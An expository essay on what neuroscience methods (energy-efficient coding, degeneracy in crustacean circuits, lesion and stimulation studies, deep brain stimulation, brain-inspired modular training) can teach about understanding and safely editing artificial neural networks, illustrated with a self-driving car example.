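The 2022 proof originally left out an assumption, as Jacob Zavatone-Veth noticed. The corrected version requires each neuron's activity to be a linear function of the factors. Whittington and colleagues also show what can happen without this requirement. For example, one neuron can represent the positive values of u, another its negative values, and two more can do the same for v. All four neurons mix a and b. None of them needs an offset, and the mean squared activity falls to 0.67, half that of the best linear code with equally strong outgoing weights.

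Splitting a and b in the same way without rotating them also gives an energy of exactly 0.67. So once neurons can divide up a range like this, separate coding no longer saves energy, and the code can again be rotated freely. Real retinas split signals, with ON cells for increases in light and OFF cells for decreases. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell and Latham, 2026) explains why this is optimal for the retina's dense codes but not for the sparse codes of the cortex. It also shows that if neurons respond differently enough from one another, the best pattern of similarities across the whole population determines what the individual neurons do. Dorrell and Latham regard this as a partial justification for studying neurons singly.

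An energy cost does seem to help in some nonlinear networks. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on inputs that combined six independent factors nonlinearly. Only the later layers separated the factors, so engineers may find neurons near the output easier to read. In simpler networks, penalties that encouraged sparse activity or sparse weights did not separate the factors. The language models that Gao and colleagues trained with sparse weights may therefore be readable for another reason, perhaps just because they have fewer connections to trace.

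Whittington and Dorrell go further and suggest that energy affects which algorithm a network learns. Their example is a task with four possible inputs (x, y, z), where x and y are each 1 or −1. The right answer is 1 if x and y match and −1 if they don't. z also encodes the answer, as Δ or −Δ. A network can use two neurons to read z, or it can assign one neuron to each of the four inputs. If energy is measured as the sum of the squared weights, it is 4/Δ for the two-neuron solution and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four-neuron solution. These are equal when Δ is about 0.82, and below that the four-neuron solution uses less energy.

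An engineer can see which solution a network uses by looking at its neurons, and this is useful to know before changing anything. Suppose two networks, one of each kind, both solve the task perfectly when Δ is 0.5. If somebody then disconnects z, the two-neuron network's output drops to zero, while the four-neuron network still outputs 0.89 or −0.89, which is close enough.

Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Most of their argument concerns the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and they admit that vision, where nobody knows the underlying algorithm, needs much more work. They also guess that spikes, plasticity rules and dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs) have little effect on the algorithm in most known cases. If so, many brain-like features do little to make a network readable. The two features that matter most in their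 account, non-negative activity and a penalty on energy use, have close equivalents in ordinary deep learning, where a neuron's activity often can't go below zero and training often penalises large weights.

### More features than neurons

The proofs about separate coding also assume that there are enough neurons to go round. Superposition is what may happen when there are not. Suppose two neurons have to carry three features, and can go negative. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two activities, 120 degrees apart:

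| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activity points in that feature's direction and treats a negative result as zero. If only B is present, the reading for A is −0.5, which counts as zero, the correct value. If A and B are both present, each reading is 0.5 instead of 1. But if each feature is present 1 per cent of the time, independently, at least two are present together in only about 3 cases out of 10,000. A network with rare features can therefore represent more of them than it has neurons and rarely misread them.

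No rotation can give each feature its own neuron, because there are three features and only two neurons. Silencing neuron 1 removes A completely but also weakens B and C by a quarter. Cutting the connection that carries A to the next layer would be a cleaner edit, but the designer would first have to find A's direction, and several later layers might use it.

Seet and colleagues expect superposition to result from training highly connected networks, but the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata has challenged the theory. Neurons may also mix signals because mixing is useful. In the fruit fly, Kenyon cells combine their inputs almost at random and spread them over about ten times as many dimensions. This may help later neurons learn to respond to particular combinations. If so, an energy penalty that removed the mixing would also remove something the fly needs.

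### Local wiring

Seet and colleagues would attack the problem through the wiring. They start from two simpler kinds of statistical model. A generalised additive model predicts y by adding up a separate function of each input:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Anyone can plot f₁ to see what x₁ contributes. A basic decision tree is also easy to follow, because it tests one input at a time. Both become harder to read as more inputs interact. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, and over a million possible interactions of all sizes. Dense networks allow any of these, and modern chips move data so easily that designers have little reason to prevent it. If communication were as slow and limited as it is in the brain, designers would have to do more inside each node and send less between nodes. Seet and colleagues expect that the resulting networks would be easier to break down into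 parts.

This is openly an argument by analogy, and the analogy is loose. A decision tree is readable because each step applies a simple rule to one input, and it would be just as readable if its parts were far apart. Local connections can also still let distant neurons affect each other. If each neuron in a row of 1,000 reaches the 10 on either side of it, a signal can cross the whole row in 100 steps. Networks trained with a penalty on wiring provide more direct evidence, though so far mostly on small tasks.

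The brain seems to be a counterexample, since its wiring is largely local and people find it very hard to read. Seet and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the neurons rather than the local wiring. They argue that biological neurons compute functions, for example in their dendrites, that are unlike the ones people use in mathematics. That could be true, but their own proposal may run into the same difficulty, because it relies on more powerful nodes to make up for the lost connections. A designer could allow only functions that people find easy to understand, but the network would probably perform worse.

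It also conflicts with Whittington and Dorrell, who think that dendrites matter little to the algorithm and that the brain is more interpretable than people often assume. Researchers could help resolve this disagreement by checking how well models with simple neurons predict recordings from real ones. Whittington and Dorrell cite several successes, including models of how animals track which way they are facing. If such models keep working in more complicated parts of the brain, unfamiliar functions inside the neurons are probably not the main problem.

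### Different settings, same behaviour

Because of degeneracy, an engineer who knows what every neuron in one network does may still be unable to apply that knowledge to another. The best-known evidence of how extensive degeneracy can be comes from the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that produces a three-part rhythm in the stomach of a lobster or crab.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They combined 5 versions of one neuron, 5 of another and 6 of the third with five or six strengths for each synapse, which made 20,250,000 circuits. Of these, 4,047,375 (20 per cent) produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared the rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst. They found that 452,516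 circuits (2.2 per cent of the total) fell within the range of the real animals on all 15 measures.

Those 452,516 circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could range from absent to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving neuron, while the seventh nearly always had to be weak. Even when Prinz and colleagues picked out 633 circuits that were within 10 per cent of a chosen circuit on all 15 measures, most synapses still varied over the full range. The simpler models in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* also had closely matched timing, yet seven of their 15 settings spanned more than 94 per cent of the allowed values.

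Real lobsters may vary less than this, because the model left out two types of neuron and simplified the rest, and because a real circuit also has to keep working as chemical signals alter it. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether searching a database of models is an adequate way to find out how animals build their circuits. That objection matters less to a designer than to a biologist, because the designer's network is itself a set of equations.

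Systems that behave alike can react differently to the same change. Suppose two cars brake whenever a signal exceeds 0.4, and in both cars a pedestrian produces a signal of 1 through two routes. The routes contribute 0.9 and 0.1 in the first car, and 0.5 each in the second. Both cars brake for every pedestrian. If an engineer cuts the first route in each car, the first car's signal falls to 0.1 and it drives on, while the second car's signal falls to 0.5 and it still brakes.

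Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested 100 models of the pyloric circuit that had similar rhythms but very different settings. They changed the settings at random by increasing amounts and recorded how often the rhythm survived. Some models lost it after much smaller changes than others. In two of the models, they also varied two synaptic strengths at a time between zero and double their usual values. For one pair of strengths, the rhythm survived in 62 per cent of that range in the first model and 88 per cent in the second. For another pair, the figures were 94 and 83 per cent, so which model was more robust depended on which strengths were varied.

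However, all 100 models were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own electrical properties than to changes in the synapses. If this is true of other circuits, it is a problem for anyone copying a connectome, because connectomes mostly leave those properties out.

Researchers can also study a circuit by disturbing it. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) gives the example of injecting current into a network of oscillators, which shifts their timing and so reveals how strongly individual neurons connect.

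A designer who has a network's exact weights is much better off than a biologist. They can test a change on an exact copy of the network, even if many other settings would have produced the same behaviour. But they cannot assume that a change is safe because it worked in another network that behaved the same way, so they have to check it again after retraining from a new starting point. If the network keeps learning, the copy and the original will also diverge, and tests on one will gradually become weaker evidence about the other.

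A designer also cannot tell from the weights alone how far it is safe to change them. Fournier and colleagues think the region of settings that preserves the rhythm is hard or even impossible to characterise in a single circuit, and their model has only 34 adjustable strengths. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take 10³⁴ simulations. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues needed several months on a computer cluster to run 20 million.

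Degeneracy also lets designers choose among the many settings that produce the behaviour they want, so they can look for one that is easy to read or tolerates changes well. Penalizing energy use is one way to narrow the search. Whittington and Dorrell note that in linear networks, a penalty on large weights is enough to tie the internal arrangement to the function. Such penalties probably won't be enough in general, since even the energy-efficient versions of the pyloric circuit can have widely different settings.

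## Lesion and stimulation experiments on chips and brains

When designers can't work out from the weights what a part of a network does, they can remove that part and see what fails. Neuroscientists have studied damaged brains this way since the nineteenth century, but they can rarely check their conclusions, because nobody has a full account of how the brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions and several other standard methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

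### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting wiring map is like a connectome, but good enough to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording simulated the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

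Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A good method for studying brains should reveal at least some of this when applied to the chip.

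Jonas and Kording lesioned every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. The rest, a little under half, had no effect.

Each of those 186 transistors does a tiny job that isn't specific to any game, such as helping to add two binary digits. Calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be misleading. Suppose a lesion spoils only additions that carry into the highest digit, and only Donkey Kong makes such an addition before its first frame. The lesion will stop Donkey Kong, but the other two games will still run. It will also stop a fourth game that makes the same kind of addition, and an engineer who removed the transistor to stop Donkey Kong would have damaged the chip's arithmetic.

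The harmless lesions are also easy to misread because the test ended at the first frame. A transistor that a game needs only for keeping score would have counted as unnecessary. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running. If the chip did nothing but add, researchers could at least learn something about addition from a lesion that stopped it.

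The other methods gave results that looked surprisingly like results from real brains:

| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several distinct types | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to brightness | The ones shown have no direct role in setting it |
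| Looking for correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs look almost independent, but the whole group does not | The parts interact in very simple ways |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ by region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps predict another | Some real influences, some errors | In Pitfall the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
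| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about the processing |

The brightness result is a warning for the car's engineers, who looked for neurons that respond to shadows. A neuron may respond to shadows because it helps to detect them, because it receives signals from neurons that do, or because it responds to something else that happens to coincide with shadows. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, found that a unit's activity in artificial networks is likewise not a reliable guide to how much it contributes to the output.

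Jonas and Kording accept the obvious objection that a brain is not a processor, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, work in parallel, and have far more inputs. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. The chip has one kind of part, no randomness and only a few thousand transistors, and the experimenter can do anything to it. Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on a brain.

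That is a good reply to anyone who thinks these methods are reliable in general. It is less persuasive about lesions to whole brain areas, which are probably more specialised than a transistor, as Jonas and Kording say of mammalian brains. They also concede that destroying the console's whole graphics chip might show roughly where the graphics come from, though they would not call that understanding. It might be enough for a designer who only wants to turn the graphics off, but the designer has to know where one module ends and the next begins. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that people know this for the processor but not for the brain, which may not have a neat hierarchy of modules.

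### Parts that cover for each other

Artificial neural networks are a fairer test of neuroscience's methods than a processor, since they are more like brains and experimenters have the same complete access to them. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposed using them to find out which of these methods work. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Northeastern University's summary of a paper by Lindsay and David Bau, makes the same proposal.

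Lesions have an obvious weakness when a network has spare parts. Suppose either of two neurons, A and B, is enough to make the car brake for a pedestrian. An engineer silences A, and the car still brakes because of B. The engineer restores A and silences B, and the car still brakes because of A. Both neurons look unnecessary, but if the engineer removes them both, the car will drive into the next pedestrian. Two other arrangements give different results:

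| Parts removed | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed | A only holds back B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| A | Works | Fails | Fails |
| B | Works | Fails | Works |
| A and B | Fails | Fails | Works |

In the last column, removing A causes a failure that also removing B would cure. Neurologists call this the Sprague effect, after a 1966 study of cats in which a second brain lesion reversed the visual impairment caused by the first.

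Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found the same thing in a network of only 19 neurons and 51 connections, which an evolutionary algorithm had shaped to play Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and about 1,650 for a person. It had clearly learned something, because its score fell to 175 when the researchers fed it noise instead of the game.

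Researchers silenced each neuron and cut each connection, one at a time. The most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 back to itself. Yet silencing neuron 0, which disabled that connection and ten others, did almost no harm.

Neuron 0 was the output for "do nothing". One of the inputs excited it, and its connection back to itself inhibited it. When the researchers cut the self-connection, neuron 0 overrode the other outputs, so the player stood still and got shot. When they also cut the exciting input, neuron 0 stopped overriding the other outputs and the score recovered. Removing the input would have been simpler, but evolution had added a second connection to cancel its effect. Designers should probably expect this sort of patch in any network that nobody designed by hand.

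Fakhar and Hilgetag's remedy is to lesion parts in many combinations and average the results. They used the Shapley value, which economists invented for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Put the parts in some order and switch them on one by one. A part i that joins a set S of working parts changes the network's performance v by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

and its Shapley value is the average of this change over every possible order.

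Let v be 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it doesn't. When either neuron is enough, the first one added raises v by 1 and the second adds nothing, so A and B each get a Shapley value of ½. That is better than the single lesions, which suggested that neither neuron did anything. But when both neurons are needed, the second one added raises v by 1, and the values are again ½ each. A designer who knows only the Shapley values therefore can't tell whether removing A would be harmless or would stop the car from braking.

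Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also calculated an interaction for each pair of connections by taking the pair's joint contribution and subtracting what each contributes while the other is disabled. In the car, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if either neuron is enough and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if both are needed, so it distinguishes the two cases.

The drawback is the number of experiments. The 51 connections alone have more than two quadrillion combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled about 70,000 across the neurons and connections. At a thousand lesions a second, silencing each neuron in a network of a million would take about 17 minutes, but silencing every pair would take 16 years. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) proposes a shortcut that replaces lesions with gradients, the slopes also used in training. In a toy network, it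 matched the Shapley values where single interventions did not, though this is weak evidence about large networks.

A single number also doesn't show what kind of contribution a part makes. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to networks with many outputs. For a network that generates faces, the extended method gives each unit a value for every pixel. This could help a designer spot the side effects of removing a unit, since one that draws glasses may also affect the mouth.

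Two methods that agree can share the same flaw. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the neurons' activities, and bigger changes went with lower scores. The size of these changes seemed to confirm the ranking from single lesions, but it was unrelated to the ranking from combined lesions. Both measurements came from removing one part at a time, so neither could show what happens when several parts are removed together.

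Some brain areas can also compensate for the loss of others. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements in primates. An animal recovers quickly from losing one of them but has a lasting deficit after losing both. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, discuss a similar case in hearing. Researchers had often attributed poor sound localisation to the loss of the primary auditory cortex, but one experiment produced a comparable deficit only when it also silenced a neighbouring area.

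Philosophers describe parts like these more exactly. Suppose the car brakes if neurons A and C are both working, or if B and D are. A is then a necessary part of one sufficient combination. It isn't sufficient for braking by itself, because it needs C, and it isn't necessary, because B and D can also make the car brake. *Lost in translation* argues that most causes in complex systems are of this kind, and that people look for single necessary or sufficient causes mainly because those are the only ones they can easily think about.

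### Sudden silence and permanent loss

A lesion can also mislead by affecting more than its target. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. In five of the rats, they then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into a part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimb. These rats could no longer do the task properly, which seemed to show that this area produces the skill.

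An accident showed otherwise, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. The researchers damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, and decided to destroy the area completely to see whether the effect would be the same. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly without having practised since. Other rats with permanent lesions also kept the skill. Stimulating the area with light disrupted the task, as the drug had, even though the same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

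Otchy and colleagues worked out the likely reason in zebra finches, whose song circuit biologists understand much better than the rat's lever-pressing circuit. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which is thought to time the song. Birds without Nif sang normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. When the researchers instead silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds sang soon afterward, but their song was a formless babble like that of birds without HVC. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

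The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. The lesion worked in four of eleven birds. HVC's background activity dropped immediately and came back over several hours. Some early songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds sang normally again. The timing of HVC's activity recovered mostly at night, so practice probably doesn't explain the recovery.

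A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose HVC is a chain of neurons, each of which sets off the next, and a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units. It gets 8 units from the previous neuron and 3 from Nif, so it fires. If Nif suddenly goes silent, the input falls to 8 and the song stops. The song would stop even if Nif supplied no information about the next note. But if the quiet neurons gradually lower their thresholds to 7.5, the chain runs again without Nif. Otchy and colleagues simulated a more realistic version and found that adjusting the thresholds, the neurons' electrical resistance or the strength of their connections could each restore the song. The recordings fit this kind of self-adjustment, though they do not show which of the three the birds use.

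An artificial network with fixed weights and thresholds does not recover this way. If an engineer sets Nif's signal to zero, the song stops for good, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that Nif contained the tune. The engineer can avoid this mistake by replacing the signal with its usual average, here 3 units, instead of zero. The chain then keeps running, which shows that it needed only the background level. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* raises the broader problem that adding or removing activity can force a brain into a state it would never reach naturally. Forcing transistors to stay on, as Jonas and Kording did, can do the same to a chip.

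If a network adjusts itself, the result of a test depends on when somebody runs it. A designer who tests on the first day, before the network has adjusted, may reject a harmless change. Undoing a change may also fail to restore the original network. If somebody reconnects Nif after the threshold has fallen to 7.5, a neuron needs only 4.5 units of stray input to fire at the wrong moment, down from 7.

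Brief interference may do no harm. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers shone 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's nerve endings in HVC while four birds sang, and the song did not measurably change. Recovery can take much longer than a few days. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches whose songs broke down for 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds eventually sang almost as before, but some of HVC's activity was still abnormal, which a test of the song alone would have missed.

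Recovery after a permanent lesion does not prove that the missing part was irrelevant, since another part may have learned to do its job. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, devised a way to tell these cases apart. They call an area permissive if others merely need it to be active, as HVC needs Nif, and instructive if it supplies information that the task uses. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns, and used light to silence the primary visual cortex in three stages:

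1. They silenced it on every third trial, and the mice did much worse on those trials.
2. They silenced it throughout every session for six days. By the first full day the mice had largely recovered.
3. They went back to silencing it on every third trial, and the mice did badly again.

If the rest of the brain had simply adjusted to losing some background input, the third stage should have done little harm. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task, and switch to another route when it is unavailable for long enough. That seems the best reading, but the continuous light reduced activity in the visual cortex by only about three quarters, so the mice may partly have learned to use what was left.

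### When other neurons take over

Silencing a few well-chosen neurons can do more damage than silencing a whole area. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) reviews experiments on memory in rodents that show this. Silencing the whole dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, often makes it harder for an animal to form memories but doesn't stop it recalling old ones. Silencing only the 6 to 9 per cent of the cells there that were active during learning disrupts recall as well. Similarly, cutting one connection of the Space Invaders network did more damage than silencing the whole neuron.

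The pattern is similar for stimulation. Activating most of the dentate gyrus impairs memory, but activating the right 5 per cent or so of its cells can make an animal behave as if it remembers. Denny and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask whether an area is necessary for memory without saying how many cells the experimenter silences, which ones, when and for how long.

They also describe an experiment by Trouche and colleagues on animals that had learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine. The researchers labelled the neurons that were active there, about 6 per cent of the main cells in one part of the hippocampus, and later silenced them with light. Neurons that had been quiet then became active and formed a different map of the same place. The animals came to associate the new map with a neutral experience, and their preference for the place disappeared.

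This is promising as a treatment but a little worrying as a model for editing an AI system, because the researchers chose which map to remove but not its replacement. Something similar could happen in an artificial network even if its weights never change. If the shadow neurons inhibit other neurons, silencing them will release those others from inhibition, and the car's behaviour will then depend on neurons that the engineers have never examined. The engineers could identify the newly active neurons by recording the rest of the network before and after the edit, but they would still have to work out what those neurons do.

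### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation is probably the best example of a modification that works well even though no one can fully explain how. Surgeons use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. They place a thin electrode in a small region deep in the brain, often the subthalamic nucleus, and connect it to a battery-powered pulse generator under the skin of the chest.

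Deep brain stimulation grew out of lesion surgery. Surgeons used to treat tremor by destroying a small piece of the thalamus, which they first stimulated to check that they had the right spot. In 1987 Alim-Louis Benabid's team in Grenoble reported that rapid stimulation alone could suppress the tremor. Since the pulses had much the same effect as a lesion, many researchers assumed that they silenced the target. Later work suggested that the pulses also excite the fibres leaving the target and interrupt abnormal rhythms. Researchers still disagree about how much each effect matters.

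Nobody can calculate the right settings for a patient in advance, so a specialist finds them by trial. The specialist can vary which of the electrode's contacts is active and the strength, width and rate of the pulses. With four contacts, 20 strengths, five widths and five rates, there are 2,000 possible settings. Specialists usually start with a standard width and rate, about 60 microseconds and 130 pulses a second, which leaves 80. They then raise the strength on each contact in small steps, noting where symptoms improve, until side effects appear. They generally choose a contact that relieves symptoms well at a strength far below the one that causes side effects.

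Many side effects come from current that spreads into nearby tissue. It can slur the patient's speech, tighten muscles in the face or hand, or cause tingling or double vision. Because doctors know the anatomy, they can often infer from the kind of side effect which way the current is spreading, and they can redirect it by choosing another contact on the electrode. They therefore rely on a partial explanation. Stimulation can also change a patient's mood or make them impulsive, and the operation carries a risk of bleeding and infection.

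Specialists can manage with a partial explanation because a bad setting usually does little harm. They can try a setting and ask the patient about its effects instead of predicting them. Tremor may fade within seconds of a change, and tingling appears just as fast, but both go away when the specialist turns the current down. This approach works less well for slow effects. Walking may take hours or days to respond, and some movement disorders take months. If a patient starts gambling, the family may be the first to notice, and turning down the current doesn't recover the money already lost. Stopping stimulation suddenly after years of treatment can also bring the symptoms back severely.

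An engineer could adjust a brain-like network in much the same way if bad effects show up quickly, do little damage and disappear when the change is undone. A warehouse cart with an emergency stop might meet these conditions, but a fleet of cars would not, because rare braking failures are unlikely to appear in an afternoon of careful adjustment and nobody can reverse a collision. The engineer also has no patient to report side effects such as a tingling hand, so somebody has to decide beforehand what to measure.

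### Using lesions to plan a change

Silencing a group of neurons in an exact copy of a network directly tests a designer's plan to silence the same group in the original. The lesion is only a clue to what would happen if the designer instead halved the neurons' output or retrained them. In the arrangement where A does nothing except hold back B, for example, removing A is disastrous, but halving its output may have no effect if half is still enough to hold back B.

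Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single lesions to test a hypothesis about a mechanism, not to map which part does what. A designer who suspects that A and B are spares for each other can predict that the car will still brake if either one is removed, but not if both are. The second prediction matters most, because the first would also hold for two irrelevant neurons. Researchers can use the same approach with a whole brain, and *Connectomes* notes that they have already tested, in living flies, a fly simulation's predictions about silencing particular neurons.

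A lesion that changes nothing is hard to interpret because the damaged part may be irrelevant, another part may do the same job, or the test may not have required the damaged part. Slonina and colleagues give an example of the third possibility from experiments in which animals had to tell rising tones from falling ones. Damage to the auditory cortex caused a severe deficit when both kinds of tone covered the same frequencies, but only a mild one when the frequencies partly overlapped, because the animals could then listen for the first or last frequency and ignore the direction.

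The car's engineers would make the same mistake if every pedestrian on their test track were walking, because the car might be braking for the movement alone.

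## Experiments with networks built on brain-like principles

Designers can try to build a network that is understandable from the start, instead of dissecting a finished one. Several groups have tried this with principles borrowed from brains, such as short wiring or sparse activity, and most can show that people understand some part of the resulting network. Few have then used that understanding to change the network and checked what else changed, as designers would need to do.

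### Charging for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, started from the fact that reordering neurons makes no difference to an artificial network, whereas in a brain long connections cost energy, space and time. They therefore gave every artificial neuron a position on a plane and added the cost of the wiring to the loss that training minimises:

ℓ = ℓ(prediction) + λ · Σ d|w|

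Here w is the strength of a connection, d is its length, and λ sets how much short wiring matters compared with correct answers. The length is A times the sideways distance between the two neurons, as a fraction of the layer's width, plus the gap between the layers. In the simplest tasks, A was 2 and the gap was 0.1. A connection to the neuron directly opposite therefore has length 0.1, while one that crosses half the layer has length 1.1 and is penalized eleven times as much for the same strength. If A is zero, every connection has the same length, and the formula becomes an ordinary penalty on large weights, which makes networks sparse but doesn't depend on distance.

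Training adjusts weights gradually, so a useful neuron can get stuck on the wrong side of its layer. Every 200 steps, the program therefore tries swapping each of the most strongly connected neurons with others in the same layer, and keeps whichever swap shortens the wiring most. Liu and colleagues call the full procedure brain-inspired modular training.

The networks it produced were easy to read on small problems. One network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two halves. Another had to compute the distance between two points, and a single neuron in one layer carried the squared distance, the natural intermediate step.

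A third network formed three modules while learning to add numbers on a "clock" with 59 hours. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. But if each module could find the answer alone, the other two would still give the right answer after one was removed. It seems more likely that each module supplies only part of the evidence. So designers with a clear diagram of the modules could still misjudge the effect of removing one.

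The most thorough check used a network that sorts points into two interlocking crescents. It ended up with six useful hidden neurons, and Liu and colleagues wrote the whole network as a formula. They then set weights to zero one at a time and plotted how the boundary between the crescents moved. Each removal caused errors. Because the network has only two inputs, the plot shows how an edit affects practically the whole input range, including points nobody chose to test. A network that drives a car using camera images has too many inputs for such a plot.

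The method reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, a one-third increase in errors, and the error on the distance formula rose about elevenfold, though it stayed small. The layout is also unstable. When Liu and colleagues added noise of about one part in a million to the clock network's initial weights, training produced noticeably different wiring in the later layers.

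In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether brain-inspired modular training also helps software that looks for circuits automatically. The software runs a digit classifier on an 8 and on a 3, copies the activity of one neuron at a time from the first run into the second, and records which copies make the output more like the output for an 8. The neurons identified this way presumably help to detect closed loops. Nainani compared five training methods and found that brain-inspired modular training gave better and sparser circuits in less time. This is useful for diagnosis, but the networks were small digit classifiers. Some of the researchers who developed the method also applied it to recurrent networks, where neurons with similar functions ended up close together. It is still unknown whether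 the method would work on a large language model.

### A car steered by 19 neurons

Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues based their networks on the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Some of the worm's circuits pass signals from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons. The group's "neural circuit policies", described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020, have the same four stages, with few connections between them. One of these networks, which kept a car in its lane, had 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron, joined by 253 synapses.

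The neurons also change speed with their input. In a simplified form, a neuron's activity v obeys

dv/dt = −(1/τ + f)v + fA

where f is the strength of the incoming signal and A is the level towards which it pulls v. If τ is 1 second, a neuron without input settles with a time constant of 1 second. When f is 4, the time constant falls to 0.2 seconds, so the neuron reacts faster to strong signals.

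The network has 19 neurons, so people can watch each one while the car drives and see how its activity relates to left and right turns. The researchers also mapped which parts of the camera image influenced the steering and found that the network relied mainly on the road ahead. It performed better on noisy images than much larger networks did, so in this case the small controller was no worse at the task.

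The 19 neurons receive 32 features that an ordinary convolutional network, with far more parameters, extracts from the camera image. If that network misidentifies the edge of a shadow as the edge of the road, the 19 neurons will respond correctly to the wrong information, and an engineer could understand all of them without finding the fault. The published tests covered driving and interpretation but not repairs.

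The group's later work focused mostly on speed and capability. In 2022 it replaced the slow step-by-step solution of the neuron's equation with an approximate formula, and in 2023 it used related networks to fly drones to a target in unfamiliar surroundings. Some of the researchers founded a company, Liquid AI, whose 2025 language models combine short convolutions with attention, the standard method for using information from earlier in a text. Those models no longer use the worm's wiring, and researchers can no longer watch every neuron in them.

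Weifeng Liu's *Rethinking Intelligence* (2026) includes high interpretability in its definition of a "brain-like neuron network", on the grounds that the connections between clusters of neurons are explicit. In Liu's example, LuminaNet, the training program splits, enlarges, connects or prunes clusters when the loss stops falling. One version ended up with 21 clusters and 119 connections, and classified 74.00 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. ResNet-18, a standard classifier with about six times as many parameters, reached 87.96 per cent. Removing all of LuminaNet's connections cut its accuracy to 23.32 per cent, so they matter, but an engineer can't tell from a diagram of the network what any of them carries.

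### A planner that people can follow by hand

Wolfgang Maass's group in Graz builds planners inspired by the brain's ability to make maps, including a hippocampus-inspired one that Yang, Maass and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. An earlier planner, which Stöckl, Yang and Maass described in 2024, works in a way that is easy to follow. It represents each situation as a point s in a space with many dimensions and each action as an arrow v. A local learning rule adjusts the points and arrows until s + v is close to the situation that follows the action. To reach a goal g, the planner scores each available action by

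v · (g − s)

which is large when the arrow points towards the goal, and takes the action with the highest score.

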